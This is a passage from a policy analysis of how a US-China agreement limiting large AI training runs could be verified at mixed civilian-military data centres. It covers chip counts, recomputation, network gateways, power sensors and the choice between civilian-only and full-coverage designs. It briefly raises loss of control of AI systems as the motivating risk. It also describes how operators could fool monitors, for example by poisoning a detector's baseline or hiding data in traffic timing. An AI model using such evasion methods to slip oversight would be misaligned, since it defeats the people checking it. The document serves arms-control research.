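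An inspector at a computing hall therefore depends heavily on records, and 39 hours is plenty of time to alter a log. An agreement could require the operator to send the inspectorate a daily hash of its job log, so that the inspectorate could detect later changes.

An honest host also needs the notice, because the army's researchers have to lock away papers and clear their screens, and someone has to decide what the visitors may see. At the briefing, the host gives the inspectors a scale map and points out the areas it considers sensitive. The inspectors need to know how many chips the closed racks hold and what connects those racks to the rest of the hall. This information may itself be secret, because it would show that the army uses the building and roughly how much. The host could get around this by labelling every closed rack "restricted", whether the army or a bank uses it. If the host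 won't give even the number of closed racks, the inspectors can't plan their visit, though the host may only be following an overcautious order.

### Managed access to the closed racks

Managed access means the two sides negotiate how much the inspectors see in each place. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the host to allow "the greatest degree of access" and lets it protect national security, but forbids it to use that right to hide a breach. The host may remove papers, shroud equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of chemical samples to testing whether listed substances are present, and in exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

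For large sites, the convention offers random selective access. The host lets inspectors look into a certain number or percentage of buildings, which the inspectors choose. Inspectors can select items inside a sensitive building in the same way. If the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern another way. It might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

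Copying these rules into an AI agreement would cause a problem because at an AI site the computers are what the inspector has come to check. An inspector can learn almost nothing from a shrouded, logged-off computer. That rarely matters at a chemical plant, where the computers are incidental. Negotiators would need an equivalent of the restricted chemical sample, a test that lets inspectors answer one agreed question about the computing and learn nothing else.

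The chip count is easier to adapt. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory, and Scher and Thiergart would check a random sample. The identifiers in the army's racks could reveal smuggled chips, and the count would reveal the project's capacity. The host might agree to let the inspector count the circuit boards with the labels covered.

Suppose the army's 1,000 chips fill 30 racks and the inspector may open any 5. If 15 of the racks held more chips than the host had stated, the inspector would have a 98 per cent chance of opening at least one. If only 3 did, the chance would be 43 per cent. Random selective access would also help with the 60 declared sites. In the worst case, closed rooms hide all five errors and inspectors have no chance of finding one. If they could look into one closed room in three at every site they visited, that chance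 would rise to about 25 per cent a year.

An inspector who can count the army's chips accurately may not need to know what they are used for. At the speed assumed for the illustrative hall, 1,000 chips would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. If the agreement banned only runs above that size, the count would be enough, provided that the army's racks could not be connected to the other 28,000 chips. A stricter limit would reduce the share of the hall that the host could safely close to inspectors. Under the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, the same 1,000 chips could break the agreement in 29 days.

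**Small pods.** Scher and Thiergart describe a way to keep groups of racks apart by dividing the chips into pods of, for example, 128. Fast cables join the chips within each pod, but its connection to the outside is too slow for pods to train a model together. One pod working alone would take more than six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A pod can still answer users' questions in text. Inspectors could check this setup by tracing cables and installing cameras, without reading any code.

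Pods would prevent the army's project from using all 1,000 chips for one training job. Image and video services might also need faster connections than the rule allows, and new training methods could make slow connections less of an obstacle. But a host could accept pods and still keep its work secret.

### Comparing the hall with its drawings

Next, the inspectors walk through the building with the drawings the host submitted. They look for rooms that the drawings omit and for cables that could join the hall to a neighbouring one. They also check whether the power and cooling equipment fits the declared number of chips.

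Full drawings could help an attacker by showing guard posts and backup generators, and the route of the army's private cable might identify the base at the other end. The host could leave such details blank and still let inspectors measure what enters the closed area. The army's 1,000 chips need about 1.4 megawatts, including cooling. If the power cables and cooling pipes serving them can support only a little more than that, several thousand chips can't be running in the area.

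A 10-megawatt supply would need an explanation, although builders often install spare capacity for later growth. Refusing to let anyone measure the cable would be more worrying than refusing to open the room, because measuring it would reveal so little about the army's work.

### Checking the work without reading it

Even if the chips and the building match the declaration, the operator may have run a banned job there the month before the inspection. The operator's log lists the jobs, and the inspector has to find out whether the entries are true and whether any are missing, ideally without seeing the data, the code or the finished models.

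An inspector can check a declared training run by having a sample of it recomputed. During training, the operator can save snapshots of the model at regular intervals. The inspector later picks one interval at random, and the operator loads the opening snapshot, code and data for that interval onto machines in a data centre that both sides trust. If those machines repeat the work and arrive at the next snapshot, the declaration was true for that interval. The inspector learns only whether the results match. Checking 1 per cent of the illustrative 100-day run would take 290 chips another 100 days.

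Scher and Thiergart warn that the method still requires access to code, which governments might guard especially closely when international tensions are high. The company might accept this for its language model if the data centre were secure enough, but the army is unlikely to send its radar images or targeting software to a building it shares with foreigners, however secure. Inspectors could therefore conclude little from a refusal to recompute an army job. A failed match on a job the host did submit would be strong evidence of a false log, once engineers had ruled out the small numerical differences that can arise when computers repeat the same work.

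**Monitoring the network.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectorate. The inspectorate can later select some of them and require the operator to supply the original data in a secure facility. The facility then checks that the declared work would have produced that data. If an operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one false record.

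The gateway makes it harder to send a secretly trained model out by cable, but doesn't prevent the training itself. It also scrambles the timing of messages and rewrites some of their technical fields, because an operator could hide data in them. Guards and cameras would still be needed to stop people from carrying the model out. The army's traffic would also have to pass through the gateway. It could remain encrypted, but the operator would have to keep the keys and might later have to decrypt a sample. If the army insisted on a separate line, a hidden model could be sent out over it.

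An ordinary power meter can't confirm that the declared work took place (*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute*, 2026), and the operator can change how much computing the chips do for a given amount of power. More detailed electrical measurements may reveal more. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to a supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. A program learned the electrical pattern of permitted activity, such as answering requests or standing idle, and raised an alarm at anything else. In the test, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary requests, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

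These results come from a single chip running a small model, and the operator in the test did not adjust its disguises to the detector. If every chip in the illustrative hall had the same false alarm rate, the inspectorate would get about 3,300 false alarms an hour. It would have to look for thousands of chips setting off the alarm at the same time, as they would during a large training run.

The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. Kimpson set the alarm level from 340 five-second recordings, and adding 18 recordings of training to that set completely hid one kind of disguised training. The monitor raised no false alarms on permitted work, so there was no sign of the fault.

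In the army's racks, such a sensor could confirm that the chips were being used only to answer requests. If the army were allowed to train small models, every training run would set off the alarm, and the alarm would not show how large the model was. The army might also object to the sensor, since specialists can sometimes recover encryption keys from the current a device draws.

Inspectors could also get information from the chips themselves. Wasil and colleagues propose building a warning into the chips' basic software that would go off if, for example, too many chips were working together. They cite as a precedent a line of Nvidia graphics cards that could detect cryptocurrency mining. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes sending puzzles to randomly chosen chips, on the theory that a chip busy with an undeclared run would answer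 late. A military chip busy with permitted secret work would also answer late, so the test alone could not distinguish between the two.

A counter that reports how many operations each chip has performed, but not their purpose, would suit a military rack best. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia meant them for finding faults, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them the weakest of three designs against an operator determined to cheat.

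### Readiness and trust in the equipment

The estimates below come from researchers and mostly assume that governments or companies pay for the work.

| Method | Estimated time before use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips | Could start immediately | Scher and Thiergart |
| Register of chip owners and locations | Under a year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Seals and packaging that show tampering | 1 to 5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
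| Secure monitoring processor beside each AI chip | Under 2 years to design and test one version | Scher and Thiergart |
| Operation counters built into new chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread widely | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
| Network gateway | A few months for a demonstration device | Cankaya and colleagues |

In 2025 Baker and colleagues expected that states could probably get round both the monitoring devices and the security features in chips until researchers made substantial progress. Interviews and whistleblower programmes needed much less preparation, although a Chinese engineer would have to worry about secrecy law.

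Work in 2026 has advanced some methods more than others. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that nobody had systematically tested whether operators could disguise training from programs that recognise it by its power use and other signals. By November, Kimpson had cited two such studies. The programs were 97 and 98 per cent accurate overall, but their detection rates fell as low as 48 and 43 per cent for some disguised fine-tuning. One study recovered most of the loss with a second test. Chip counters and cryptographic proofs of training, which a treaty would need most, were still among the least developed methods.

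Several of these methods also require a device that both governments trust, and neither would trust the other to build it. The Chinese government would suspect an American device of copying the army's data, and the American government would suspect a Chinese device of sending false reports. The chips raise the same problem, since the hall may contain Nvidia chips designed in the United States and Huawei chips designed in China. A manufacturer could alter a circuit in ways that are very hard to see and that a software update could not repair. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single inspection technique sufficient against a capable state.

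The host could check the inspectorate's devices for tampering by comparing their finished chips with a published design under a scanner, though Baker and colleagues list this among the problems still to solve. It could also dismantle a random share of the devices. If the inspectorate brought 20 and the host picked 10 at random to cut open, a single doctored device would have a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection. If 5 were doctored, the chance that all of them escaped would be less than 2 per cent.

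The network gateway does not require a processor that both sides trust. A passive glass splitter sends part of the light in a cable down a second path, so the host can see every hash sent to the inspectorate and check that it contains nothing else. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs. The gateway is still only a design, and the secure facility that would check the original data would also have to be trusted.

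### Seals and cameras

Before leaving, the inspectors want to make sure the hall stays as they found it. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts numbered seals on nuclear containers and checks them on later visits. At a computing hall, inspectors could seal the closed racks and the network switches that keep the pods apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also recommends that AI hardware show signs of interference, on the grounds that this is a more realistic aim than building hardware no state can break into.

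Technicians will break some seals to replace failed chips. The agreement would need a repair procedure in which they record the old and new serial numbers and keep the faulty part. An unexplained broken seal would show that someone had opened the rack, but not why.

Scher and Thiergart want the inspectorate to install its own cameras and point them at the chips. In the part of the site the army uses, a camera could also record faces and badges, or show that staff had started working nights before a military exercise. The host could ask that the cameras show only the backs of the racks, and that the recordings stay on site in a sealed box until an inspector needed them to explain a broken seal. If the host refused every camera position, the inspectors would have to return more often.

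### The report

A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. The team sends a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning. The host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can ask the inspectorate not to share confidential details unrelated to chemical weapons with anyone outside it. The report must assess how much access the host gave and how far that access allowed the inspectors to do their job.

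Inspectors of the illustrative hall might report that the 28,000 civilian chips matched the declaration, that a sample of the company's training run recomputed correctly, and that the host had closed 30 racks but let them open 5 and measure the power supply. They might add that they could not establish what the army had computed. Governments could then decide whether this gap was large enough to matter under the agreed limit.

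The more often honest hosts would refuse a check, the less a refusal should count against the host. Suppose a foreign government starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that the hall has hosted a banned run, and thinks that every cheat and 80 per cent of honest hosts would refuse to open the army's racks fully. A refusal should raise its suspicion only to 12 per cent. The inspectors then offer a less revealing check, such as measuring the power cable. If 90 per cent of cheats but only 10 per cent of honest hosts would refuse that as well, a second refusal should raise the suspicion to 56 per cent.

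Even that is much weaker evidence than finding 5,000 undeclared chips or a training log that fails recomputation. But the calculation shows why the duty to offer other means of checking matters so much at a mixed-use site. Almost any army would refuse to open its racks to inspectors, but a host that is only protecting a legitimate secret has little reason to reject every substitute.

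## Limiting the agreement to civilian training

Negotiators could avoid the dispute over the army's racks by limiting the agreement to frontier training by companies and other civilian bodies, and exempting military sites and programmes. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a version in which a new international organisation would certify countries whose regulation of civilian AI meets common standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries. National regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn trade secrets.

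### The case for leaving armies out

China's strongest models come from commercial firms such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, while the PLA's published contracts are mostly small. An agreement limited to civilian sites would therefore cover nearly all the frontier training that outsiders know of in China. Trager and colleagues noted in 2023 that most frontier development across the whole industry was private, and they expected the serious risks to appear there first.

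One of those risks is loss of control, in which developers can't correct or stop an AI system that pursues aims they did not intend. This risk depends much more on how capable the system is than on who ordered it. A company that trains an office assistant with 10²⁶ FLOP may run a greater risk of losing control than an army that trains a ship detector on a hundred chips. If companies carry out all of the world's largest training runs, an agreement that supervises companies will cover most of this risk.

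Armies are also the hardest part to include. At a February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of general principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. A Beijing Daily reporter quoted there thinks both declined partly because military AI involves such sensitive secrets that governments can hardly verify each other's compliance, and each fears that the other would cheat. Since neither government would sign a statement of principles, they are unlikely to open their military data centers to inspectors soon.

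A narrow agreement could be reached sooner and expanded later. Belfield notes that the first inspection rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in the late 1950s and early 1960s, applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Scher and colleagues attribute this omission to the difficulty of detecting underground tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit those tests to 150 kilotons.

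But the test ban also shows the limits of a partial agreement. Both countries moved their tests underground and went on testing for more than 25 years. The treaty cut radioactive fallout but did far less to slow the development of new warheads. Under a civilian-only AI agreement, the largest training runs could similarly move to exempt sites.

Military-civil fusion in one respect strengthens the case for limiting the agreement to civilian training. Trager and colleagues expect civilian rules to influence military AI indirectly, because armies build on civilian technology and governments could test monitoring methods on companies first. The more the PLA relies on commercial models, the more of its AI will have been trained under supervision.

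### Four ways out

A civilian-only agreement needs a definition of "civilian". Trager and colleagues count all AI as civilian except systems built under the state's direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. By that definition, a model that Alibaba trained for its own customers would remain civilian even if the PLA used it every day. But they also write that the distinction depends on the context in which the technology is used, which would make the PLA's copy military. An army-funded project at a university under a civilian ministry could count as either civilian or military.

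Even with a clear definition of civilian training, dangerous work could fall outside the agreement. Sites could be relabelled as military, models could be handed to the army, and staff and machines could move to military projects. The military could also do its own frontier training runs, which would be exempt from the start.

**Relabelled sites.** A simple exemption for military sites would let China end inspections at a declared site by transferring it to the PLA. Suppose a company declares the illustrative hall of 29,000 chips, and a year later the Chinese government announces that the PLA has taken it over. The inspectors would leave, and within a hundred days the PLA could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on chips the inspectors had already counted.

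Fusion makes relabelling more likely in China than in the United States, mainly because the Chinese government would face less resistance. A state-owned operator would have no reason to object, and a private one would have little chance of winning in court. An American administration could also take over a data centre. Scher and colleagues mention eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation, as a legal route to bringing American chips under control. However, the owner could sue, and the press would probably report the case long before the military took over the facility.

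The best remedy is permanent listing, under which any site that has once appeared in a declaration would stay under inspection whoever owned it later, as would any chips that left the site. A notice period would give less protection. With six months' notice, inspectors could watch the hall for longer than the illustrative run takes, but the army could start its run on the day they left. Permanent listing wouldn't stop a government from building a new hall and calling it military from the first day, but construction would take longer than transferring a lease, and foreign satellites might see it.

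**Models handed to the army.** An army that takes over a finished civilian model benefits from the whole training run. If it trains the model for another 30 days on 1,000 chips, it adds about 10²⁴ FLOP, only 1 per cent of the compute the company used in the illustrative run. The extra training could stop the model from refusing dangerous requests, or teach it to plan cyberattacks.

Fusion makes almost no difference for open-weight models. Any army can download Alibaba's Qwen, and PLA units have asked for it by name. Fusion matters more when a company doesn't release the weights of its best model. The Chinese government could use the intelligence law to obtain a copy for intelligence work and forbid the company to disclose the request, whereas an American company could contest such a demand.

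Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that already exist when their agreement begins. The army's 1,000 chips would reach that limit in about three days. The limit would have to apply to the army, so it doesn't fit a civilian-only agreement. On the civilian side, inspectors could try to keep a model inside the data centre where the company trained it, though this wouldn't help with a model the company has already published. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the method would take one to five years to develop and warn that its security must hold against insiders working for the host country.

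A civilian-only agreement would therefore do better to require safety tests before a company publishes or delivers a model than to try to control what the army does with it afterwards. Inspectors would at least have supervised the largest part of the training, but they couldn't rule out that the army had since made the model more dangerous, especially if it had enough chips for further training on the scale of the original run.

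Chips have serial numbers, so an inspectorate could notice if 5,000 of them were moved from a declared hall to a defence university. The rule for relabelled sites would cover these chips too, since they would still be inspected after the move. Staff who moved would be harder to track, and their knowledge may matter more than the chips.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that improved methods cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability to a third each year. If that continued for two years, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵. An army project with 1,000 chips would take nearly eight years to train the model with today's methods, but less than 11 months with the improved ones. Engineers who joined the project from a leading company could bring those methods with them without taking any files.

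This kind of exchange is an open aim of Chinese policy, so it is more likely in China than in a country where companies and the army operate separately, but it isn't unique to China. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes the line between civilian and military assets as "dangerously blurred", because armed forces increasingly use public cloud services, general-purpose models and civilian researchers. It recommends that research institutions disclose military funding and affiliations, and separate civilian staff, models, infrastructure and money from military ones.

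An inspectorate could also keep in touch with researchers. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and in their draft they suggest interviewing those who have worked on restricted topics and checking where they now work. If forty senior engineers left a declared developer for a defence university in the same month, inspectors would have good reason to ask why. But the rule would work only weakly for knowledge, though it would work well for chips. A civilian-only agreement would give inspectors no right to follow the engineers into the university, and a Chinese engineer who talked freely might fear prosecution.

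**Exempt military runs.** An army could train its own frontier model at a military site without violating a civilian-only agreement. This is the most serious of the four problems, because the risk of losing control of a model is no smaller when the military develops it.

Military-civil fusion gives the PLA less reason to pay for a frontier training run of its own, because it can take good models from Alibaba or DeepSeek. The PLA's published contracts contain no sign of such a run. A limit on companies would change that incentive, because the military exemption would become the only legal way to train a larger model. Fusion would then make the exemption easier to use, since the Chinese government could move a company's engineers, data and chips into a military programme with less resistance than most governments would meet. The United States has more AI chips and a larger defence budget, so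 Beijing would have at least as much reason to fear an exempt American run as Washington would have to fear a Chinese one.

The simplest remedy is to apply the limit to military as well as civilian training, even if inspectors visit only civilian sites. Each government would then have to rely on its own intelligence to check the other's military sites. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that in many cases states may trust their intelligence services to identify all the relevant military facilities. But the arrangements it discusses also verify what happens at those facilities. Without that verification, a government could locate a data center and still not know what its chips are computing. The paper also warns that some dangerous military uses of AI may not need an easily detected facility.

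Others think armies should have to accept checks as well. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for "rigorous multi-party verification" of military AI and for shared equipment to monitor how much computing goes into it. It bases this partly on the hypothesis that the amount of computing predicts certain risks better in military AI than in AI generally. That may be true of very large general-purpose models, but it is less plausible for drones and targeting software, which can be dangerous even with small models. A limit on frontier training would not cover such systems, however it was designed.

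### India's separation plan

In 2006, India and the United States had to separate the civilian and military parts of a dual-use industry, India's nuclear sector. India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so American law barred most nuclear trade with it. For almost 30 years, only inspections of all a country's nuclear activities had counted as adequate assurance under that law. India wanted foreign reactors and fuel to power its growing economy. *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), by India's Ministry of External Affairs, gives this need as the background to the deal. In return for the reactors and fuel, India offered to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and open the civilian ones to the IAEA.

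India had 22 thermal power reactors in operation or under construction and put 14 of them on the civilian list. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh promised to offer these 14 for inspection in stages between 2006 and 2014 (Parliament of India, 2006). Dawn's *US-India nuclear accord* reports that six of them, including two still under construction, were already under IAEA safeguards, so the plan put eight more under safeguards and left eight outside. An Indian official said the excluded power reactors would count as part of the military programme.

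India largely decided for itself which reactors to classify as civilian. A few days before President Bush arrived in New Delhi, Singh told lawmakers that the civilian reactors would make up 65 per cent of the country's thermal nuclear capacity, and Arms Control Today's *Bush, Singh Advance Nuclear Deal* notes that the United States accepted that share. The eight exempt reactors included the two largest of Indian design, the 540-megawatt units 3 and 4 at Tarapur (final list in Prema (2006), *N-separation plan tabled in Parliament*). India also excluded its programme of breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. Frontline's *Hurdles ahead* reports arguments about their strategic importance and the secret know-how involved.

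The 65 per cent figure makes the plan sound more reassuring than it was. The Congressional Research Service (2006), which advises the US Congress, reported that American experts thought the kinds of facility on the list mattered as well as the number, since some pose a greater risk than others. A single 220-megawatt heavy-water reactor outside the plan could in principle make enough plutonium for several warheads a year. Imported uranium for the civilian reactors could also free India's scarce ore for the exempt ones. The Congressional Research Service described the result as a "lower level of assurance" than Congress had previously required. Congress passed the necessary waivers in December 2006.

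Inspectors gained access to eight more reactors and could now check that material in the 14 stayed in civilian use. They learned nothing about how much plutonium India was making elsewhere. That gap was tolerable because everyone already knew that India had nuclear weapons, and the plan was never meant to show otherwise. A similar gap would matter more in an AI agreement that limits the size of training runs, because a single exempt run could defeat the agreement's purpose.

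Declaring a similar percentage of AI computing would leave a great deal outside an agreement. According to figures in People's Daily, China has about 1.9 million petaFLOPS of AI computing capacity. If those figures use the same precision as the usual rating of an H100, about one petaFLOPS, the total equals 1.9 million H100s. Declaring 65 per cent would leave out the equivalent of about 670,000 H100s, enough to fill 23 halls like the illustrative one. The chips would not all be in one place or suitable for one training run, but even a small part of them would be enough for one.

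The plan gave useful protection against relabelling by providing for safeguards against withdrawing inspected material from civilian use at any time. But India kept the sole right to decide which of its future reactors would be civilian. The same combination in an AI agreement would secure the halls that exist at signature but leave out any new hall that the government chose to call military. Since AI chips go out of date within a few years, most of the important computing could soon be in new halls.

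### China's own offer to the IAEA

China already chooses which of its nuclear facilities IAEA inspectors may see. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) to accept inspections, but all five have offered some civilian facilities. The practice began partly because countries such as West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would disadvantage only their industries.

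China's agreement came into force in 1989. The Chinese government lists civilian facilities, the IAEA selects some of them for inspection, and China can later take a facility off the list. In its annual conclusions on the five states, the IAEA reports only on nuclear material in the facilities it has selected. It doesn't say whether all of those states' nuclear material is in peaceful use, whereas it does for many countries without nuclear weapons.

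These offers provide very little assurance about the five states' weapons programmes, and nobody expects them to. An AI agreement on the same model would show that some Chinese data centres were doing what their owners said, but not that China was keeping to a limit on training, because Beijing could leave out any hall where it meant to break the limit. It could still be a useful first step, because Chinese officials would be familiar with this kind of agreement and inspectors could learn to count chips and check training records at sites where the host had nothing to hide.

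Another idea in the IAEA's founding statute would suit a civilian-only agreement better. The statute, as quoted by Belfield, requires the agency to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not "further any military purpose". This restriction applies to the assistance wherever it goes. Belfield wants access to advanced chips to be the main reward for joining his proposed AI agency. If China could buy more American chips by signing an agreement, the agreement could permanently ban military use of those chips, and inspectors could check their serial numbers. The ban would not cover Huawei's chips, which China could then reserve for military use, as India could with its own uranium.

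### Defence exemptions in AI law

The EU AI Act also exempts AI systems that companies or governments market or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A system with both a military and a civilian purpose stays under the act. A treaty could apply the same rule to computing sites. The mixed-use hall would then count as civilian because of its commercial customers, and its owner could not get it exempted by renting a few racks to the army.

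The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with many more members than the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention excludes matters of national defence, and governments don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. The second exemption is broader because intelligence agencies and police forces may also rely on it.

These exemptions have made military AI harder to study. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exemptions in many of the countries it covered and left defence out of its survey. Governments often don't publish their rules for military AI, so outsiders can't tell whether a country has secret rules or none. Perhaps nobody outside a defence ministry knows whether it tests its models for dangerous behaviour.

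Neither law gives foreign inspectors a right to visit data centres, so the exemptions did not reduce governments' assurance about each other's training runs. The exemptions show how easily negotiators leave defence out, but they are poor evidence that an arms control agreement can work without covering defence. When a European government exempts its own army, the country's courts and parliament can still supervise the army. But Beijing could not count on the US Congress to tell it about a secret Pentagon training run, and Washington would learn even less from China's legislature.

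### Keeping military and civilian computing apart

A civilian-only agreement would work better if the civilian sites were purely civilian. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, because visits and chip counts at a military base could expose secrets. They rate this as highly feasible and think it would take one or two years. To make the sites purely civilian, the agreement would also have to bar military customers from declared data centres. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* suggests something similar for research institutions.

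The army project would have to leave the mixed-use hall. It could take its 1,000 chips to a building with a 1.4-megawatt supply. Even if it had to buy new chips, they would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give for H100s. No rack in the hall would then hold military secrets, so the host would lose its best excuse for keeping a rack closed to inspectors.

A refusal would become much stronger evidence of cheating. In the earlier example, a refusal to open the army's racks raised a foreign government's suspicion only from 10 to 12 per cent, because 80 per cent of honest hosts would also have refused. If only 5 per cent of honest hosts would refuse to open a rack once the army had left, while every cheat still would, a refusal should raise suspicion from 10 to 69 per cent.

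Separation would also make the owners of civilian halls safer in a war. Under Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an enemy may lawfully attack a civilian object that makes an effective contribution to military action. It is unclear how this applies to a data centre with a few military customers, but Alibaba would have a better claim to protection if it had none. The PLA would be less safe, because an enemy could be more confident about which buildings to strike once the PLA's computing was concentrated in its own halls.

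Beijing would probably object mainly that separation reverses its own policy. Fusion encourages the PLA to use civilian infrastructure, and a ban on military customers would force it to build or buy capacity that it can now rent. Small users, such as a missile institute that needs 400 chips for two weeks, would lose most. American cloud companies would object too, although they already run separate data centres for the government's most secret work. The Chinese state could also requisition a civilian hall in a crisis under its mobilisation law. An agreement could require immediate notice of any requisition and let the other side suspend its obligations until the inspectors returned.

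The ban would be hard to enforce against customers who hide their identities. Defence universities in China already rent servers through little-known resellers. A data centre operator might honestly report that it had no military customers while one of its customers was training a model for the PLA. Inspectors could ask operators to identify every customer that used more than, say, 500 chips for a week, but Chinese companies would worry that the list would reach American sanctions officials.

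Secure processors attached to the chips might one day help. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes devices that could block ordinary civilian chips from training on certain dangerous biological data, so that such work could take place only in controlled facilities. It also suggests, more speculatively, that a chip might detect that it was operating a military drone and lock itself. Recognising military work in general would be much harder, since a fishing agency and a navy might use the same program to find ships in satellite images.

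Even if civilian and military facilities were perfectly separated, an agreement limited to civilian training would not cover the army's own sites. A government planning a large military training run might welcome that limit, since it would give the government an innocent explanation for a new hall full of AI chips.

### Covering every large site

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a draft treaty with no military exemption. Its 16-chip threshold for declaring a site and its limits on training apply to armies and intelligence agencies as well as companies. Private owners could keep their data centres under the treaty.

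Scher and colleagues expect armies and intelligence agencies to want no monitoring. Their draft therefore allows less physical access for foreign inspectors, more automatic monitoring and stricter security during visits at sites that matter for national security. Operators must still show that they are not carrying out forbidden training at these sites. If the inspectorate decides that its methods can't give enough assurance, the operator must switch off the chips, and inspectors must be able to confirm that they stay off.

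The lighter access may not be enough to satisfy an army, because the draft also requires governments to report every training run above 10²² FLOP before it starts and to include the training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing. At the speed assumed for the illustrative hall, the army's 1,000 chips would reach 10²² FLOP in about seven hours. A PLA laboratory that trained a medium-sized model on radar images would have to show American inspectors the images, though the inspectors could not take copies. The draft lets the inspectorate exempt activities it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, but the United States and China could each veto an exemption for the other's army.

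Much of this intrusion comes from the draft's very low limits. An agreement that banned only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and covered only sites with at least 10,000 chips could intrude far less on armies. At a military hall, inspectors might need to know only the number of chips, how they are connected and the total power supply. The agreement would not cover the PLA's smaller projects. However, it would also miss a cluster just below 10,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about nine and a half months. Lowering the chip threshold would narrow this gap but bring more military sites under the agreement.

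Scher and colleagues also warn that countries may see different rules for different sites as unfair. Fusion increases this risk. Beijing could claim lighter access for any commercial hall with an army customer, and Washington would struggle to prove the claim exaggerated. A quota might help, but it would have to apply to each group of connected chips. If each country could label 5 per cent of its total capacity as sensitive, a country with a million H100s could label 50,000 of them, more than the illustrative frontier run needs. Limiting each sensitive site to 5,000 connected chips would keep the lighter checks away from the places where they could do the most harm.

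### Choosing between the designs

If the main worry is loss of control, a training limit that exempts both armies is too weak, however many companies accept it. The largest runs are civilian today, but the exemption would give governments a reason to move them to the military. A reasonable first agreement would apply the limit to armies but inspect only civilian sites, especially if declared halls stayed listed permanently and served no military customers. Neither army would have to admit foreign inspectors, but the agreement would depend on each government's ability to detect a large military run through its own intelligence.

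An agreement covering every large site would give more assurance but would probably take much longer to negotiate. The table compares the designs without the additional rules.

| Design | What it covers | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian-only agreement | Frontier training at civilian sites | The location and capacity of civilian halls, and some details of companies' training | Any run at a military site, including a former civilian hall |
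| Physical separation | Frontier training at civilian sites with no military customers | The same, with more detail about customers; it also becomes easier to tell which other halls are military | Any run at a military site, and military customers who rent through resellers |
| Every large site | All sites above a set size, with lighter checks at military ones | The location and capacity of military halls, and possibly the code and data of military training runs | Sites below the threshold, and well-hidden ones, which Baker and colleagues expect inspectors to struggle to find |

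## Checking for large training runs outside the agreement

If an agreement exempts military sites, or limits military training without inspecting it, each government has to work out from outside what the other's military could train. It would rely on national technical means: its own satellites, signals collection and other intelligence methods. Analysts in Washington would need to know whether any exempt or hidden programme had enough chips for a frontier training run, since one such run could defeat the agreement, but they wouldn't need to know about every computer the PLA owns.

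### How long a run would take

The time a run takes is its total FLOP divided by the combined useful speed of its chips. At the illustrative hall's speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second per chip, 10,000 chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take them 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

| Size of run | 10,000 chips | 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 6 days |
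| 10²⁶ FLOP | 289 days | 58 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 years | 289 days |

Analysts can also use the formula to work out the smallest programme they must be able to detect. Completing 10²⁶ FLOP within a year takes about 7,900 such chips, which together draw about 11 megawatts. If an intelligence service were confident that no exempt programme had that many chips, it could rule out a run of that size for the coming year.

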